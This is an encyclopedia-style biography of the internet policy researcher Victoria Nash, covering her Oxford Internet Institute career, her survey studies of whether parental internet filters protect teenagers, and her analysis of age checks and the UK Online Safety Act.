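# Victoria Nash: her career and her work on internet policy at the Oxford Internet Institute

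## Training, posts and advisory roles

Victoria (Vicki) Nash is a political theorist who works on internet policy, especially how governments and companies should treat children online. She is Associate Professor and Senior Policy Fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a University of Oxford department that studies the social effects of digital technology. She joined the OII in 2002, a year after it was founded, and was its Director from March 2021 to December 2025.

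She and the psychologist Andrew Przybylski have used surveys to test whether internet filters protect teenagers. She has written with William Dutton, Lisa Felton and others about free expression, age checks and the Online Safety Act, a 2023 UK law that requires online services to assess and reduce risks to their users. She also argues in public about current proposals, such as banning under-16s from social media. Australia's introduction of such a ban prompted Magdalen College's *Is an under-16 social media ban the right course?* (2026).

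### From political theory to a think tank

Nash trained in politics rather than technology. In the University of Oxford's *Academia meets tech policy*, an interview that the domain-name company Nominet first published in February 2020, she recalled that her earliest ambition was to be prime minister. At school she liked English, languages and economics better than any technical subject. She was in the first generation of her family to go to university. Magdalen College lists her under 1991, which by Oxford custom is the year a student arrives. Her staff profile at the Oxford Internet Institute lists a BA in Politics, Philosophy and Economics, an MPhil in Politics from Magdalen in 1996, and a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in Politics from Nuffield College in 1999.

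Nash's doctoral thesis, *The politics of locality* (1999), addressed a dispute between liberal and communitarian political philosophers. Communitarians had accused liberals of picturing people as self-made individuals who choose their values independently, when families, neighbourhoods and traditions shape them. Some also demanded a politics built around community. Nash argued that liberals were right to refuse that demand but had rejected something useful along with it. She used the philosopher Charles Taylor's distinction between ontological questions (what people and societies are like) and normative ones (what politics ought to promote). Someone can accept that communities shape people without concluding that the state should promote communal values.

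Nash found that liberal theorists already relied on assumptions about social embeddedness, but piecemeal and mostly without citing evidence. As a test case, she compared the liberal account of tolerance with social psychologists' findings on hostility between groups. She judged the liberal account too narrow because it left out some of the most virulent kinds of hostility, such as antipathy based on race or gender. She also concluded that social intolerance may do at least as much harm as political intolerance, since it erodes people's self-respect. A liberal theory that took this seriously would have to attend to local life as well as the nation-state, and to empirical detail.

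That last demand carried over from her thesis to her later work. In *Victoria Nash*, the Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit, describes her research interests as the "normative policy implications of evidence" about children's use of the internet. This is much the same pairing of liberal principle and data, applied to a new subject.

By the time she finished, Nash had decided that she liked the practical implications of the work best and wanted a job in policy. After lecturing in politics at Oxford, she spent about two years at the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank in London. There she directed the Communities Initiative programme and wrote its interim report, *Reclaiming Community* (2002).

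The Labour government at the time wanted "civic renewal" and hoped that volunteering would help bring it about. Nash questioned that hope at the start of *Any Volunteers for the Good Society?* (Paxton and Nash, 2002), a collection she co-edited. She wrote that civic renewal involves civil, moral and democratic engagement, and that volunteering might serve the moral kind by teaching people to understand the needs of others. But people who volunteer for money or to improve their CVs may not gain that moral benefit. Most of her contributors still favoured some reward for volunteers. David Blunkett, then Home Secretary, provided the foreword, which suggests the work was close to government.

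For the programme's longer report, *Making Sense of Community* (Nash and Christie, 2003), the researchers spent eight months in three Coventry neighbourhoods, Earlsdon, Canley and Hillfields, running focus groups with residents and interviewing local officials and others. They deliberately used a thin idea of community, which required only varied local ties that were civil and minimally trusting, because many people's closest relationships lie elsewhere. The recommendations included regular audits of places where people can meet, new youth clubs and 20mph zones. Nash and Christie also wanted more research on whether online communication could bring together residents of different social groups, and suggested neighbourhood email networks for new housing developments. This was about as close as the recommendations came to Nash's later subject, and she had already changed jobs when the report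 appeared.

### The institute and the "research broker"

The OII was a very new employer. Andrew Graham, an economist who was then running Balliol College as Acting Master, and Derek Wyatt, a Labour MP, had each been looking for a way to bring the internet into academic and public life, and they joined forces in 2000. Graham later wrote the history himself. As Graham recounts in *The Origins of the Oxford Internet Institute*, the software entrepreneur Stephanie Shirley offered £10 million through her foundation on condition that public money matched it. David Miliband, who headed the Policy Unit at 10 Downing Street, told Graham to do more work on the wider benefits of the scheme. Graham duly wrote a supplement on its benefits to the public, and in April 2001 the funding council for English universities agreed to pay £5 million over five years. (The second £5 million that he had expected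 never arrived in full.)

The OII was therefore expected from the start to be useful outside the university, and the first longer-term academic post it advertised, early in 2002, was for a "Policy and Research Officer". Nash took it up that August, a month after Dutton arrived as the first full-time Director. In September the institute held its launch conference, on integrating research and policy, for nearly 300 people from industry, academia and politics.

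Nash said that before she joined the OII she was living in Oxford, tired of commuting to London and looking for policy jobs closer to home. She had no experience of the technology industry, and she told her University of Oxford interviewer that the learning curve was "very sharp". She did have experience as a "research broker", her phrase for someone who gets academic findings to the people who might use them in government, companies and civil society, and she said the institute's founders had not wanted an ivory tower.

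A policy fellow at the OII therefore does policy work as well as the usual academic research and teaching. Nash was also, for a time, Course Director of the institute's summer programme for doctoral students. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, describes the policy fellow as responsible for connecting OII research with policy and practice. The Senior Policy Fellow has a broader role, leading the whole department's engagement in digital policy, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. In practice, this means sitting on advisory panels and giving expert evidence to policy consultations. *Victoria Nash*, a page from the institute's OxTEC project, records her giving such evidence in the UK and the European Union.

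While Nash was there, the department began offering graduate degrees, starting with a doctorate in 2006 and adding a master's course in 2009, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our History*. Nash moved from officer to Policy and Research Fellow, and by early 2020 she was Deputy Director, Senior Policy Fellow and Associate Professor.

The evidence for the exact dates of these middle steps is weaker. *Dr. Victoria Nash*, an entry on ScholarLink, a website that helps students with university applications, lists her as Director of Graduate Studies from 2010 to 2014, Deputy Director and Senior Policy Fellow from August 2014, and Associate Professor from January 2019. The entry matches Oxford's documents on her arrival in August 2002 and her term as Director, which is some reason to believe the other dates, though not a strong one.

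### The directorship, 2021 to 2025

Headhunters found Dutton, but the OII now takes its directors from its own faculty. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Announcing the OII's next Director* (2021), a Steering Board chooses one of the institute's academics for a three-year term, and the university's Social Sciences Division must approve the choice. The 2021 board had fifteen members, nearly all of them institute staff. Philip Howard, then Director, chaired it, and its members included Nash as Deputy Director and Przybylski as Director of Research.

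The Oxford Internet Institute announced Nash's appointment on 29 January 2021, the day the division approved it. She was due to start on 23 September, when Howard's term ended. On 17 March the institute announced that Howard would step down early to spend more time helping governments and civil society deal with disinformation about Covid. Nash took over on 26 March. She had worked under all three of her predecessors, Dutton, Helen Margetts and Howard.

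Three years from that date would have ended in March 2024, and three years from the original start date in September 2024. In July 2024 the institute announced, in *Dr Nash's OII Directorship extended to end 2025* (2024), that she would stay until the end of 2025. The extension was timed around the building works so that she could see the department into its new home before stepping down. The Steering Board and the division again had to agree.

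In autumn 2025, the OII's staff and students moved from three separate buildings on St Giles, in central Oxford, to the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities. Schwarzman, an American financier, funded the building, and a separate gift from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a German charity, made it possible for the OII to move in. The Oxford Internet Institute (2025) linked the foundation's gift to a plan to make the department part of an international network for research and teaching on artificial intelligence. In the week of the move, Nash, as Director, predicted that having everyone in one place would "transform how we work".

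In October the Oxford Internet Institute (2025) named Scott Hale as Nash's successor. Hale, who uses computational methods to study misinformation and communication across languages, became Director in January 2026. Kathryn Eccles, who works on digital technology and cultural heritage, became Deputy Director at the same time. Nash went back to being Associate Professor and Senior Policy Fellow.

In these announcements, Conrad Young, who chairs the OII's Advisory Board, credited Nash in 2024 with helping to rebuild "a sense of community after the pandemic", and the institute wrote in 2025 that she had deepened its engagement with policymakers. Both claims may well be true, but departments tend to praise their directors in press releases, and neither claim came with a figure or an example. The extension is better evidence that her colleagues were content with her, since two bodies had to approve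 it, although the building gave them a practical reason not to change directors then.

Some websites give out-of-date titles for Nash, so it helps to check the date of the page. FOSI and OxTEC still list her as Director, and The Conversation and the Blavatnik School of Government still list her as Deputy Director, an earlier post.

### Advisory roles and declared funding

Nash has sat on many committees. On her Oxford Internet Institute profile, she describes this work as part of her duties in science communication and policy outreach, and states that all of the roles were unpaid.

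Two of Nash's advisory roles were at Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Ofcom first regulated broadcasting and telecoms and now also enforces the Online Safety Act, which makes it the most important public body in her field. She served on its Consumer Panel and on the advisory panel for Making Sense of Media, its media literacy programme. She also served on the Evidence Group of the UK Council for Internet Safety, a forum for government, companies, charities and researchers.

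Nash has also held seats at organisations with quite different interests. These include the Coalition for a Digital Economy (COADEC), which lobbies for British technology start-ups, and the research network of ECPAT, which campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. She sat on Nominet's policy stakeholder committee, so she advised the company that published the 2020 interview. She also lists the Education Task Force against Hate Speech, the Internet Commission, the UK Internet Governance Forum, and advisory boards for particular projects at Facebook, Google and Parentzone, an organisation that advises families about life online.

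The same Oxford Internet Institute profile lists the funders of Nash's work over five years. The public funders were UK taxpayers and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The others were Google UK, the philanthropies Luminate and the Oak Foundation, and the John Fell Fund, Oxford's internal research fund. Nash does not date the list, give amounts or say which funders supported which projects. The department dropped "Digital" from its name in February 2023, so at least some of the money is probably older than that. Her committee seats are also undated, and she may have given up several of them.

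Google is the most important of these connections because it has both funded some of her work and received her unpaid advice, and she writes about laws that would constrain it. Nash discloses both connections. Her other advisory roles are varied enough that it is hard to call her an advocate for any one sector, since a start-up lobby and a campaign against child exploitation will rarely want the same clause in a bill. Still, even an unpaid adviser can come to share the views of the people she advises, and that applies to Ofcom's panels as much as to Facebook's. The Google connection matters more for her judgements about what companies can reasonably do than for her survey results, which other researchers can check against the data.

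## Surveys testing whether internet filters protect teenagers

Nash's survey findings on internet filters come from two papers she published with Przybylski in 2017 and 2018. An internet filter is software or a network setting that blocks chosen kinds of website or content for a household or device. In both papers, they compared teenagers whose parents used a filter with those whose parents did not. Przybylski designed the analyses, and they interpreted the results and wrote the papers together.

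### Filtering by default

By then, filters were government policy. *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms*, a report by the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free expression online, traces the policy to the Bailey Review of 2011, which called for parents to make an "active choice" about filters. In 2013 David Cameron's government persuaded the four largest broadband providers, BT, TalkTalk, Sky and Virgin Media, to offer filters covering every device on a home connection. Cameron promised parents "one click to protect your whole home". Major providers later filtered new connections unless customers turned the filter off.

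Nash thought the motive for universal filtering was respectable. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Internet Filtering* (2017), an interview about the first paper, she compared filters to the television "watershed", the hour after which British broadcasters may show programmes meant for adults. She said that a universal measure may be the only way to help children whose carers would never act on their own. But she wanted evidence that filters worked, including for those children, before anyone imposed them on every household.

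Part of her reason was that filters both under-block, because new sites and apps appear faster than anyone can list them, and over-block, catching pages that children may need. The Open Rights Group ran a tool for checking whether British providers were blocking a site, and by its count more than 1,300 complaints about wrongly blocked sites had succeeded. Providers unblocked 98 sites offering counselling, support or mental health services. At least 59 sites for victims of domestic violence or sexual abuse had been blocked at some point. The group opposes default filtering and used keyword searches to estimate further errors, but the successful complaints are solid evidence because the providers reversed those blocks.

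Nash and Przybylski worried most about gay, bisexual and transgender teenagers, who may have nowhere but the internet to look for information about health and relationships. In a 2017 Oxford Internet Institute press release, *Study casts doubt on whether internet filters in the home protect teenagers*, Nash said that young people "deserve to know that we have clear evidence" before adults ask them to accept such restrictions.

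### The 2017 study

Two earlier studies had found no link between home filters and what adolescents encountered, and a third had found only modest effects. Przybylski and Nash, in *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017), looked again, using interviews that Ofcom had already carried out. Between April and June 2015, Ofcom's interviewers visited homes across the UK and spoke separately to 515 adolescents aged 12 to 15 and to a carer of each. The carers said whether they used their broadband provider's whole-home filter. The adolescents said whether any of seven unpleasant things had happened to them online in the past year:

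- Someone had pretended to be them (4.3%).
- Someone had used their password to get at their information (3.9%).
- They had seen something sexual that made them uncomfortable (2.0%).
- They had seen or received something scary or troubling (3.2%).
- Someone had cheated them out of money (1.5%).
- A stranger had contacted them, wanting to be friends (8.1%).
- They had felt under pressure to send photos or information (1.8%).

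About one in seven reported at least one of these. Przybylski and Nash predicted that adolescents in filtered homes would report fewer, and that filters would protect adolescents less if they knew how to switch them off.

They tested each prediction with a chi-square test. This gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if filters and bad experiences were unrelated. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. A high p-value could mean either that there is no link or that the sample was too small to find one, so they also calculated Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no link means the data are five times as probable if there is no link as if there is one. They treated anything above 3 as support and anything between a third and 3 as equivocal.

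Both predictions failed. None of the seven experiences was significantly rarer in filtered homes, and the Bayes factors in favour of no link ranged from 1.44 to 12.29. The only significant difference among the seven was that adolescents in filtered homes were more likely to have felt under pressure to share something (5 of 108, against 3 of 264 in unfiltered homes; p = 0.035). That result rests on only eight adolescents, and with this many tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

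The combined measure showed a difference in the same direction, with 24 of the 108 filtered adolescents (22%) reporting at least one bad experience, compared with 38 of the 264 unfiltered (14%). The difference fell just short of statistical significance and had the weakest Bayes factor, 1.44. Cohen's (2017) Reuters Health article, *Children with filtering software on their home computers less likely to report*, gave the opposite result, 17% with filters and 22% without. The counts and correlations in the accepted manuscript contradict those figures.

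The manuscript gives the number of filter users as 115, or 34% of valid answers, but 115 is 29% of the 392 carers who answered yes or no. Weighting may explain the gap, since other percentages in the manuscript are weighted to match the UK population. The counts printed for impersonation are clearly copied by mistake from those for "any experience", so readers cannot recalculate the highest Bayes factor, 12.29.

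A bigger weakness is the choice of outcomes, which came from Ofcom. A filter that blocks pornography sites has no obvious way to stop someone stealing a password or impersonating a classmate. The outcome that filters are most clearly meant to prevent is uncomfortable sexual content, and only ten adolescents in the comparison reported it. The Bayes factor for that item favoured no link (5.81), but ten reports are very little evidence for judging a national policy. The evidence on the second prediction was even weaker, because only twelve adolescents in filtered homes knew how to disable a filter. Nash told her interviewer that technical know-how seemed to make "very little difference", but a group of twelve is weak support for that conclusion.

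### Sexual material and the number needed to filter

The second paper, *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), dealt with this directly by covering only sexual material. Przybylski and Nash began with EU Kids Online II, a 2010 survey of children and their parents in 25 European countries. They used only the responses for children aged 11 to 16, and had usable data for 13,176 parent-child pairs. Parents told an interviewer whether they used parental controls or other means of blocking some types of website. Children filled in a paper questionnaire and sealed it in an envelope. It asked whether they had seen four kinds of image or video in the past year: nudity, someone's "private parts", people having sex, and violent sex.

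To judge whether any benefit was large enough to matter, the authors adapted a measure from medicine, the "number needed to treat", which is how many patients must take a drug for one more to benefit. The number needed to filter is how many households must use a filter for one more child to avoid seeing a given kind of content. It is 1 divided by the difference in risk between children with and without filters. Of the 10,014 children without filters, 1,737 (17.3%) had seen nudity, compared with 367 (11.6%) of the 3,162 with filters. The difference is 5.7 percentage points, and 1 divided by 0.057 is about 17 households.

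The authors then ran a new survey in 2018 with 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15 and their carers. They preregistered it by publishing their analysis plan before collecting the data, so they could not pick a flattering analysis afterwards. They asked about the past six months, and about filters from mobile as well as broadband providers. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the paper.

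| Material seen | Europe, no filter | Europe, filter | Households per child | Britain, no filter | Britain, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 17.3% | 11.6% | 17 | 36.2% | 32.3% |
| "Private parts" | 11.8% | 8.0% | 26 | 26.1% | 25.8% |
| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 24 | 20.4% | 22.5% |
| Violent sex | 3.7% | 2.4% | 77 | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| Any of these | 23.2% | 16.5% | 15 | 39.1% | 39.4% |

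All the European differences were significant, as expected in a sample that large. But the authors had decided, using a standard from clinical research, that a filter would be worthwhile only if fewer than 10 households had to use it, and the European figures for the four kinds of material ranged from 17 to 77. In Britain the only significant difference was for violent pornography, and it went in the opposite direction, with adolescents in filtered homes nearly twice as likely to have seen it.

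The threshold of 10 is stricter than it looks, because filters would have to lower the risk of exposure by more than 10 percentage points to meet it. For nudity in Europe, that means preventing well over half of all exposure. No filter could meet the threshold for violent pornography, because only 3.7% of children without filters had seen any. Even a perfect filter would have to be installed in 27 households to protect one child. The threshold, which is borrowed from medicine, also doesn't account for how much trouble a filter is to a family compared with a course of treatment, or how bad the exposure would have been.

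In *Parental controls ineffective at preventing teens from seeing pornography, new research finds* (2018), its press release for the paper, the Oxford Internet Institute reported the European result by stating that more than 99.5% of whether a young person saw sexual material had to do with factors other than filters. This correctly describes the statistical variance, but most readers will take it to mean that filters did almost nothing. The same table shows that children in filtered homes were about a third less likely to have seen nudity.

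### Was the evidence "conclusive"?

Przybylski and Nash wrote that the British survey "delivered conclusive evidence that filters were not effective", and ended by calling filters "entirely ineffective". Both claims were too strong, because families were not randomly assigned filters, and those who used them may have differed from the others in ways that affect what a teenager sees.

One such difference, which could hide a real benefit of filters, is that some parents install them because something has already gone wrong. The homes with the most trouble are then also the homes with filters. *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* (Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone, 2023) reports that in one Spanish survey, nearly half of parents of children aged 6 to 9 said they would start using filters if their child suffered cyberbullying. Such reactions could explain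 the violent pornography result better than the idea that filters cause teenagers to seek out such material. However, the survey behind that result questioned everyone only once, so it cannot show whether the filters or the trouble came first.

Age biases the European figures the other way, making filters look more effective. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use filters as parents of 16-year-olds (29% against 15%), and 11-year-olds had seen far less sexual material anyway. If the age groups were the same size, age alone would account for about 2 of the 5.7 percentage points in the observed gap for nudity. The figure of 17 households is not adjusted for age, so the true number may well be higher.

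The surveys relied on carers to report whether they used a filter. In the 2015 interviews, 24% did not know. By 2018 only 5% said they did not know, but the authors had no technical check on the other carers' answers. If some were wrong, households with and without filters would look more alike than they really were. The adolescents' answers are also imprecise. The authors acknowledged that a question about images of "someone naked" also covers health information and 18-rated films. A good filter might properly let some of that through.

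The British survey still helps show how large a benefit filters could have had. For any sexual material, the counts give a 95% confidence interval from about 6 percentage points less exposure in filtered homes to about 6.5 points more. The study's threshold, a benefit of 10 points, lies well outside that interval. For nudity alone, the interval extends to 10 points less, so an effect as large as the European one remains possible. Filters, as British families actually used them, probably did not spare many 14- and 15-year-olds from seeing sexual material, although the policy promised to keep children safe with one click.

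Some of the exposure may have taken place on a friend's phone, but this matters less for policy than for science. In 2017 Przybylski and Nash anticipated the objection that exposure outside the home is not a failure of the home filter. They replied that a policy built around home filters would still be failing, because teenagers do not stay at home.

Both papers called for randomised trials, which is hard to reconcile with the word "conclusive". The 2017 paper proposed recruiting households as they signed up for internet service. Assigning filters at random would spread worried parents and younger children evenly between the groups. The 2018 paper added that researchers should use technical means to verify whether a filter was running and what the adolescents had viewed. It also called for research into alternatives, including education and age checks on pornography sites. Nash's comment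 in the press release was more careful than the paper's conclusion. She said that filtering seems an intuitively good solution and "it's disappointing that the evidence does not back that up".

### Research since 2018

No one seems to have run that trial. The most useful later work is the review by Stoilova and colleagues, who searched for studies of parental controls published between 2010 and March 2021. Parental controls are a broader category than filters and include time limits and monitoring apps. Of the 40 studies they analysed, 30 reported outcomes. Seventeen found some benefit, 12 found no change, 6 found that controls limited children's opportunities, and 8 found harm such as family conflict or distrust. (Some studies count more than once, including Nash's 2018 paper, with a small benefit in Europe and none in Britain.)

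The benefits of parental controls were generally small, and 20 of the 30 studies were surveys, which, like Nash's, had trouble separating cause from effect, so the count of seventeen to twelve is only weak support for controls. An Australian school study found that pupils saw much less pornography after a control app was introduced, but the school had also brought in media literacy lessons and tougher punishments, so the app may not have caused the drop. The only study the reviewers classed as experimental, on maltreated adolescent girls in the United States, found that control software on its own did not reduce exposure to sexual content. The reviewers advised against relying on controls alone but thought controls could help as part of open conversation within a family.

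They also described tests of filters that the European Commission supported between 2013 and 2016. The filters were better at blocking pornography than other harmful content, worked poorly in languages other than English, and blocked a worrying amount of innocent material. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* notes that parental controls work well at home only if parents set them up correctly, and that children can pressure parents into relaxing them.

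Neither of Nash's papers separated accidental viewing of pornography from deliberate viewing, and filters might well help more with accidental viewing. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions to Prevent Adolescents’ Exposure*, Turvey, McKay and colleagues (2024) asked eight Australian parents and four teenagers about two hypothetical tools, one using face scans and the other combining a filter with monitoring. Both groups thought that such tools could prevent accidental viewing but that a determined teenager would get round them. Twelve people's opinions are not evidence that the tools work, but a future trial should measure accidental and deliberate viewing separately.

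*Parents' Survey* (Tutor, 2025), written for the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, reported on 1,001 parents who all used filters. Seventeen percent said their child had come across pornography by accident with the filter on, and 61% said filters had interfered with searches for other things at least sometimes. The survey cannot show whether filters reduce exposure, because it included no families without filters and interviewed no children. Tutor also misreads the results in claiming that 48% of parents said filters worked rarely or only some of the time. The survey's chart shows that 42% said "most of the time" and 6% said "some of the time".

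The newest findings concern social media apps, where a home filter that blocks whole websites is of limited use. ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026) describes an internal study by Meta and the University of Chicago, disclosed in a Los Angeles trial, which found that parental supervision, including time limits, had little effect on teenagers' compulsive use. Horváth (2026), in *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten*, reported an independent test of 86 safety features for young people on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Fifty-one failed: 34 gave inadequate protection, nine could not be made to work, and eight were too deep in the settings for a child to find. The platforms dispute several findings, and the researchers did not test the supervision tools that parents control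 from their own accounts.

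## Analysis of free expression, age checks and the Online Safety Act

Nash had worked since at least 2009 on how a country can protect children online without needlessly limiting what adults and children may say and read. The concern about over-blocking in the filter papers is part of that question. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to protect children, and it also gives children a right to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds".

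### Two camps meet in Oxford

According to the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), the Oak Foundation gave it a grant in 2009 to start a dialogue between child protection charities and free speech campaigners, with Nash as principal investigator. The two sides met that October, with representatives from the NSPCC (a British children's charity), ECPAT, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. *Child Protection and Freedom of Expression Online* (Powell, Hills and Nash, 2010) summarises the discussion.

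Some of the guests disagreed widely in their position papers. Adam Thierer, from a Washington think tank, wanted parents to set their own "household standard" with better tools, which would make government regulation of content less and less necessary. John Carr and Zoë Hilton, who spoke for children's charities, called the state the child protection agency of last resort. They wanted every internet device sold to consumers to come with safety software already set up.

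Free speech campaigners and child protection groups both blamed their poor relations on a moral panic about predatory strangers. The panic made the campaigners look indifferent to children and the child protection groups look like censors. It also led to clumsy law enforcement, as when Pennsylvania prosecutors charged six high school students with child pornography offences for consensually texting each other semi-nude photos of themselves.

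Nearly everyone accepted that internet providers could voluntarily block images of child sexual abuse, and everyone wanted open rules on how sites are added to and removed from block lists. They disagreed over whether governments should order any blocking, and over whether filters should be on by default, which became British policy a few years later. They agreed that good policy is not specific to one technology, uses precise language, targets a particular risk and has measurable goals that are later checked. Powell and colleagues made no specific recommendations, and few people would disagree that law should be precise. But Nash later used the first of these criteria, that policy should not be specific to one technology, in her criticism of the Online Safety Act.

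She also worked on a broader study for UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. In *Freedom of Connection*, Dutton, Dopatka and colleagues (2010) combined existing research with case studies of laws and technical measures that affect online expression. They sorted these into six arenas: technical measures such as filtering, digital rights, industrial policy (including copyright), the protection of users (including children), the running of networks, and security. They concluded that freedom can erode without anyone intending it. For example, a record company might want pirate sites blocked, a ministry might want to trace fraudsters, and a charity might want filters, without any of them thinking about free speech. The study offers a framework and doesn't measure how much each arena contributes, but it explains why Nash keeps asking about the side effects of well-meant rules.

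### Age checks, from gambling to pornography

Age assurance is any method of checking or estimating a user's age, such as inspecting identity documents or analysing a face. Nash first studied it at length in a project that ran from December 2012 to December 2013. *Effective age verification techniques* (Nash, O'Connell and colleagues, 2016) examines what other industries could learn from online gambling. It draws on 38 interviews with people from gambling firms, online shops, makers of social games, regulators, identity companies and children's charities. Bwin.Party, a gambling company, paid for the work and stood to benefit if it found that licensed gambling firms check ages well.

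In Britain, a gambling site typically compares a customer's details with records such as the electoral roll and credit histories, which covered some 85 to 90% of adults. Anyone who appears in them is almost certainly 18 or over. The method fails for younger ages, because a person missing from the records may be 6, 15 or an adult with no credit history. An interviewee from a charity told the team that they had not heard of "a single case" since the law changed of a child gambling online just by ticking a box to say they were 18. One regulator put reported breaches at fewer than 20 a year. Both accounts leave out children who were not caught. A 2023 government review of gambling also judged the online checks effective, according to Biometric Update's *UK government says online age verification is effective*.

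Enforcement mattered as much as technology. Gambling firms had to pass audits to keep their licences, and each knew that its licensed rivals bore the same cost. Online shops also faced laws against selling alcohol or knives to children, but the authorities rarely enforced them, so shops had little reason to pay for good checks.

The authors opposed requiring such checks everywhere, writing that children should not be "age-gated at every step". They argued that the burden of checks, including lost time and privacy, should be proportionate to the risk, and that a site usually needs to know only that a customer is over 18. They thought mandatory checks on social media would be "heavy-handed" because parents would have less say in when their children were ready to join.

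Nash next led a panel of seven academics for the Department for Culture, Media and Sport. In *Identifying the routes by which children view pornography online*, Nash, Adler and colleagues (2015) noted that the evidence of harm to children was limited and mostly correlational, although they understood that the department considered the harm settled and did not expect them to challenge it. They did not object to acting as a precaution, but said this made it "doubly important" that measures worked and did little collateral damage.

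The panel listed eleven possible routes to pornography, and pornography sites were only one of them. In a 2013 survey of British children aged 9 to 16, 7% had seen sexual images on social networks in the past year, 6% on television or in films, and 5% in pop-up adverts. Some children come across such material by accident, some look for it and some feel pressure from others to watch it, so a measure that helps one group may not help the rest. No one on the panel could think of a policy that would greatly reduce viewing overall.

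The panel still thought that British pornography companies should check ages at least as stringently as gambling firms did, while protecting users' privacy. It suggested discussing age checks with Twitter and Tumblr, which allowed adult content, and reconsidering compulsory sex and relationships education. It also raised the possibility of legally requiring internet providers to offer households free filters, an idea that Nash's own surveys soon gave reason to doubt. The government published the report in February 2016 alongside a consultation on age checks for pornography. "There is no magic bullet here", Nash said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Report assesses routes by which children access online pornography*, pointing to education as well as age checks.

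Parliament passed an age-check law for pornography sites in 2017, but it never took effect. According to Thurman, a media researcher in Munich, this was partly because the law did not cover social media.

The Online Safety Act closes that gap. Services that publish pornography, and social media services that allow it, must now use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from it. Some of the largest pornography sites had until 25 July 2025 to comply. Crockford, Clements and Ryan (2025) note in *The Online Safety Act* that Reddit and Bluesky also brought in age controls. The Act goes further than the panel did because it also binds foreign services with enough British users.

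The law protects privacy less than Nash advised. Gilbert (2025) explains in *Should the government repeal the Online Safety Act?* that each service chooses how to check ages and may use payment cards, face scans or identity documents, and that a passport reveals far more than an age. In its *Briefing* (2025) for MPs, the Internet Society asked why the system relied on third parties without sufficient guarantees. Denmark's national login, by contrast, can confirm that someone is over 18 without disclosing anything else. Nash's gambling team had praised Denmark's electronic identity scheme years earlier, but the scheme depends on a population register, which Britain does not have.

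Demand for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, also jumped when the checks began. The 2015 panel had warned that frustrated teenagers would use VPNs to get round stronger filters. Gilbert replies that age checks need not be anything like 100% effective to reduce harm. That is probably right about accidental viewing but less convincing about determined 16-year-olds. One baseline for judging the results is a survey of 1,020 people aged 16 to 21 that the Children's Commissioner for England carried out before the July deadline. The Christian Institute's *Children's tsar* reports that 70% of them had seen pornography online.

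### From White Paper to law

The Online Safety Act grew out of a proposal that Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin made in 2018 for the charity Carnegie UK. They proposed that social media platforms should have a statutory duty of care for the online spaces they build, similar to the duty employers have under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The 1974 Act requires employers to take reasonable care to prevent harm, without listing every hazard in advance.

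The government took up the duty of care in its Online Harms White Paper, which Lesh and Harris date to April 2019 in *You're On Mute*. The Bill then changed repeatedly. Politicians argued over whether it should cover material that is legal but harmful to adults, and the final Act imposes no duties on services regarding such material. Committees added age checks for pornography and measures against sharing intimate images without consent. The Act became law in 2023, and Ofcom has brought it into effect in stages.

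*Online Safety Regulation* (Hishon, Rennie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the duties as they stood in December 2025. Search engines and services where users can see each other's posts must assess the risk of illegal content at least once a year. The Act lists more than 130 priority offences, which Ofcom groups into 17 kinds. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also assess content that is legal but harmful to them. Pornography and material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders make up the most serious class, followed by bullying, violence and dangerous stunts. The company rates each risk and must take proportionate steps to reduce it. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend steps, and a company that follows all the relevant measures counts as complying with the duties they cover.

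### Content first, design second

Nash made her main criticism of the Bill in *Expert Comment* in February 2023, while it was still in Parliament, with Lisa Felton, a visiting policy fellow at the OII. They compared the Bill to "an old synthetic Christmas tree, with half the branches missing". They wanted systems-based regulation, meaning rules on how a service is designed and run rather than on which content it may carry. They argued that users write the posts, but platforms decide which posts to amplify and to whom. They said the Bill tried to regulate both content and systems and did "neither very well", with content taking precedence throughout.

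Suppose a 14-year-old watches one video about self-harm to the end, and the feed on her app keeps sending her more. A pure content rule would apply to each post separately, and the company would have to take down or hide from her any post in a forbidden category. A sad lyric or a photograph of old scars may well be allowed. Even if the moderators got every decision right, the feed would keep recommending such posts, because the rule doesn't change how it selects them. A pure design rule would apply to that selection process. The company would have to test what the feed sends to 14-year-olds before launching it, and then perhaps limit how often one theme can recur, or stop treating long viewing times as a sign that a user wants more. It might not have to delete anything, which would also be better for people who post material like the lyric.

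The real Act addresses both content and design. It puts self-harm content in its most serious class and requires the risk assessment to consider the service's design. But if the same feed keeps the girl up until three in the morning with harmless dance videos, she still comes to some harm, and a law organised around kinds of content can do little to help her.

Nash and Felton also called the omission of business models "troubling", and mentioned unethical uses of data among the risks that have little to do with content. Business models are connected to feeds because a company that sells advertising earns more when people keep scrolling. Nash and Felton also feared that companies would apply the law over-zealously and restrict what people, especially children and teenagers, could say and find.

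Nash and Felton's later article, *Treating the symptoms or the disease?* (2024), is less critical about design. They accept that the finished Act includes measures to regulate it, but argue that Parliament did not fully embrace this approach. They also think the law has problems with proportionality and accountability, and that its inherited focus on content controls may make it less effective as services change.

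### Replies and other critics

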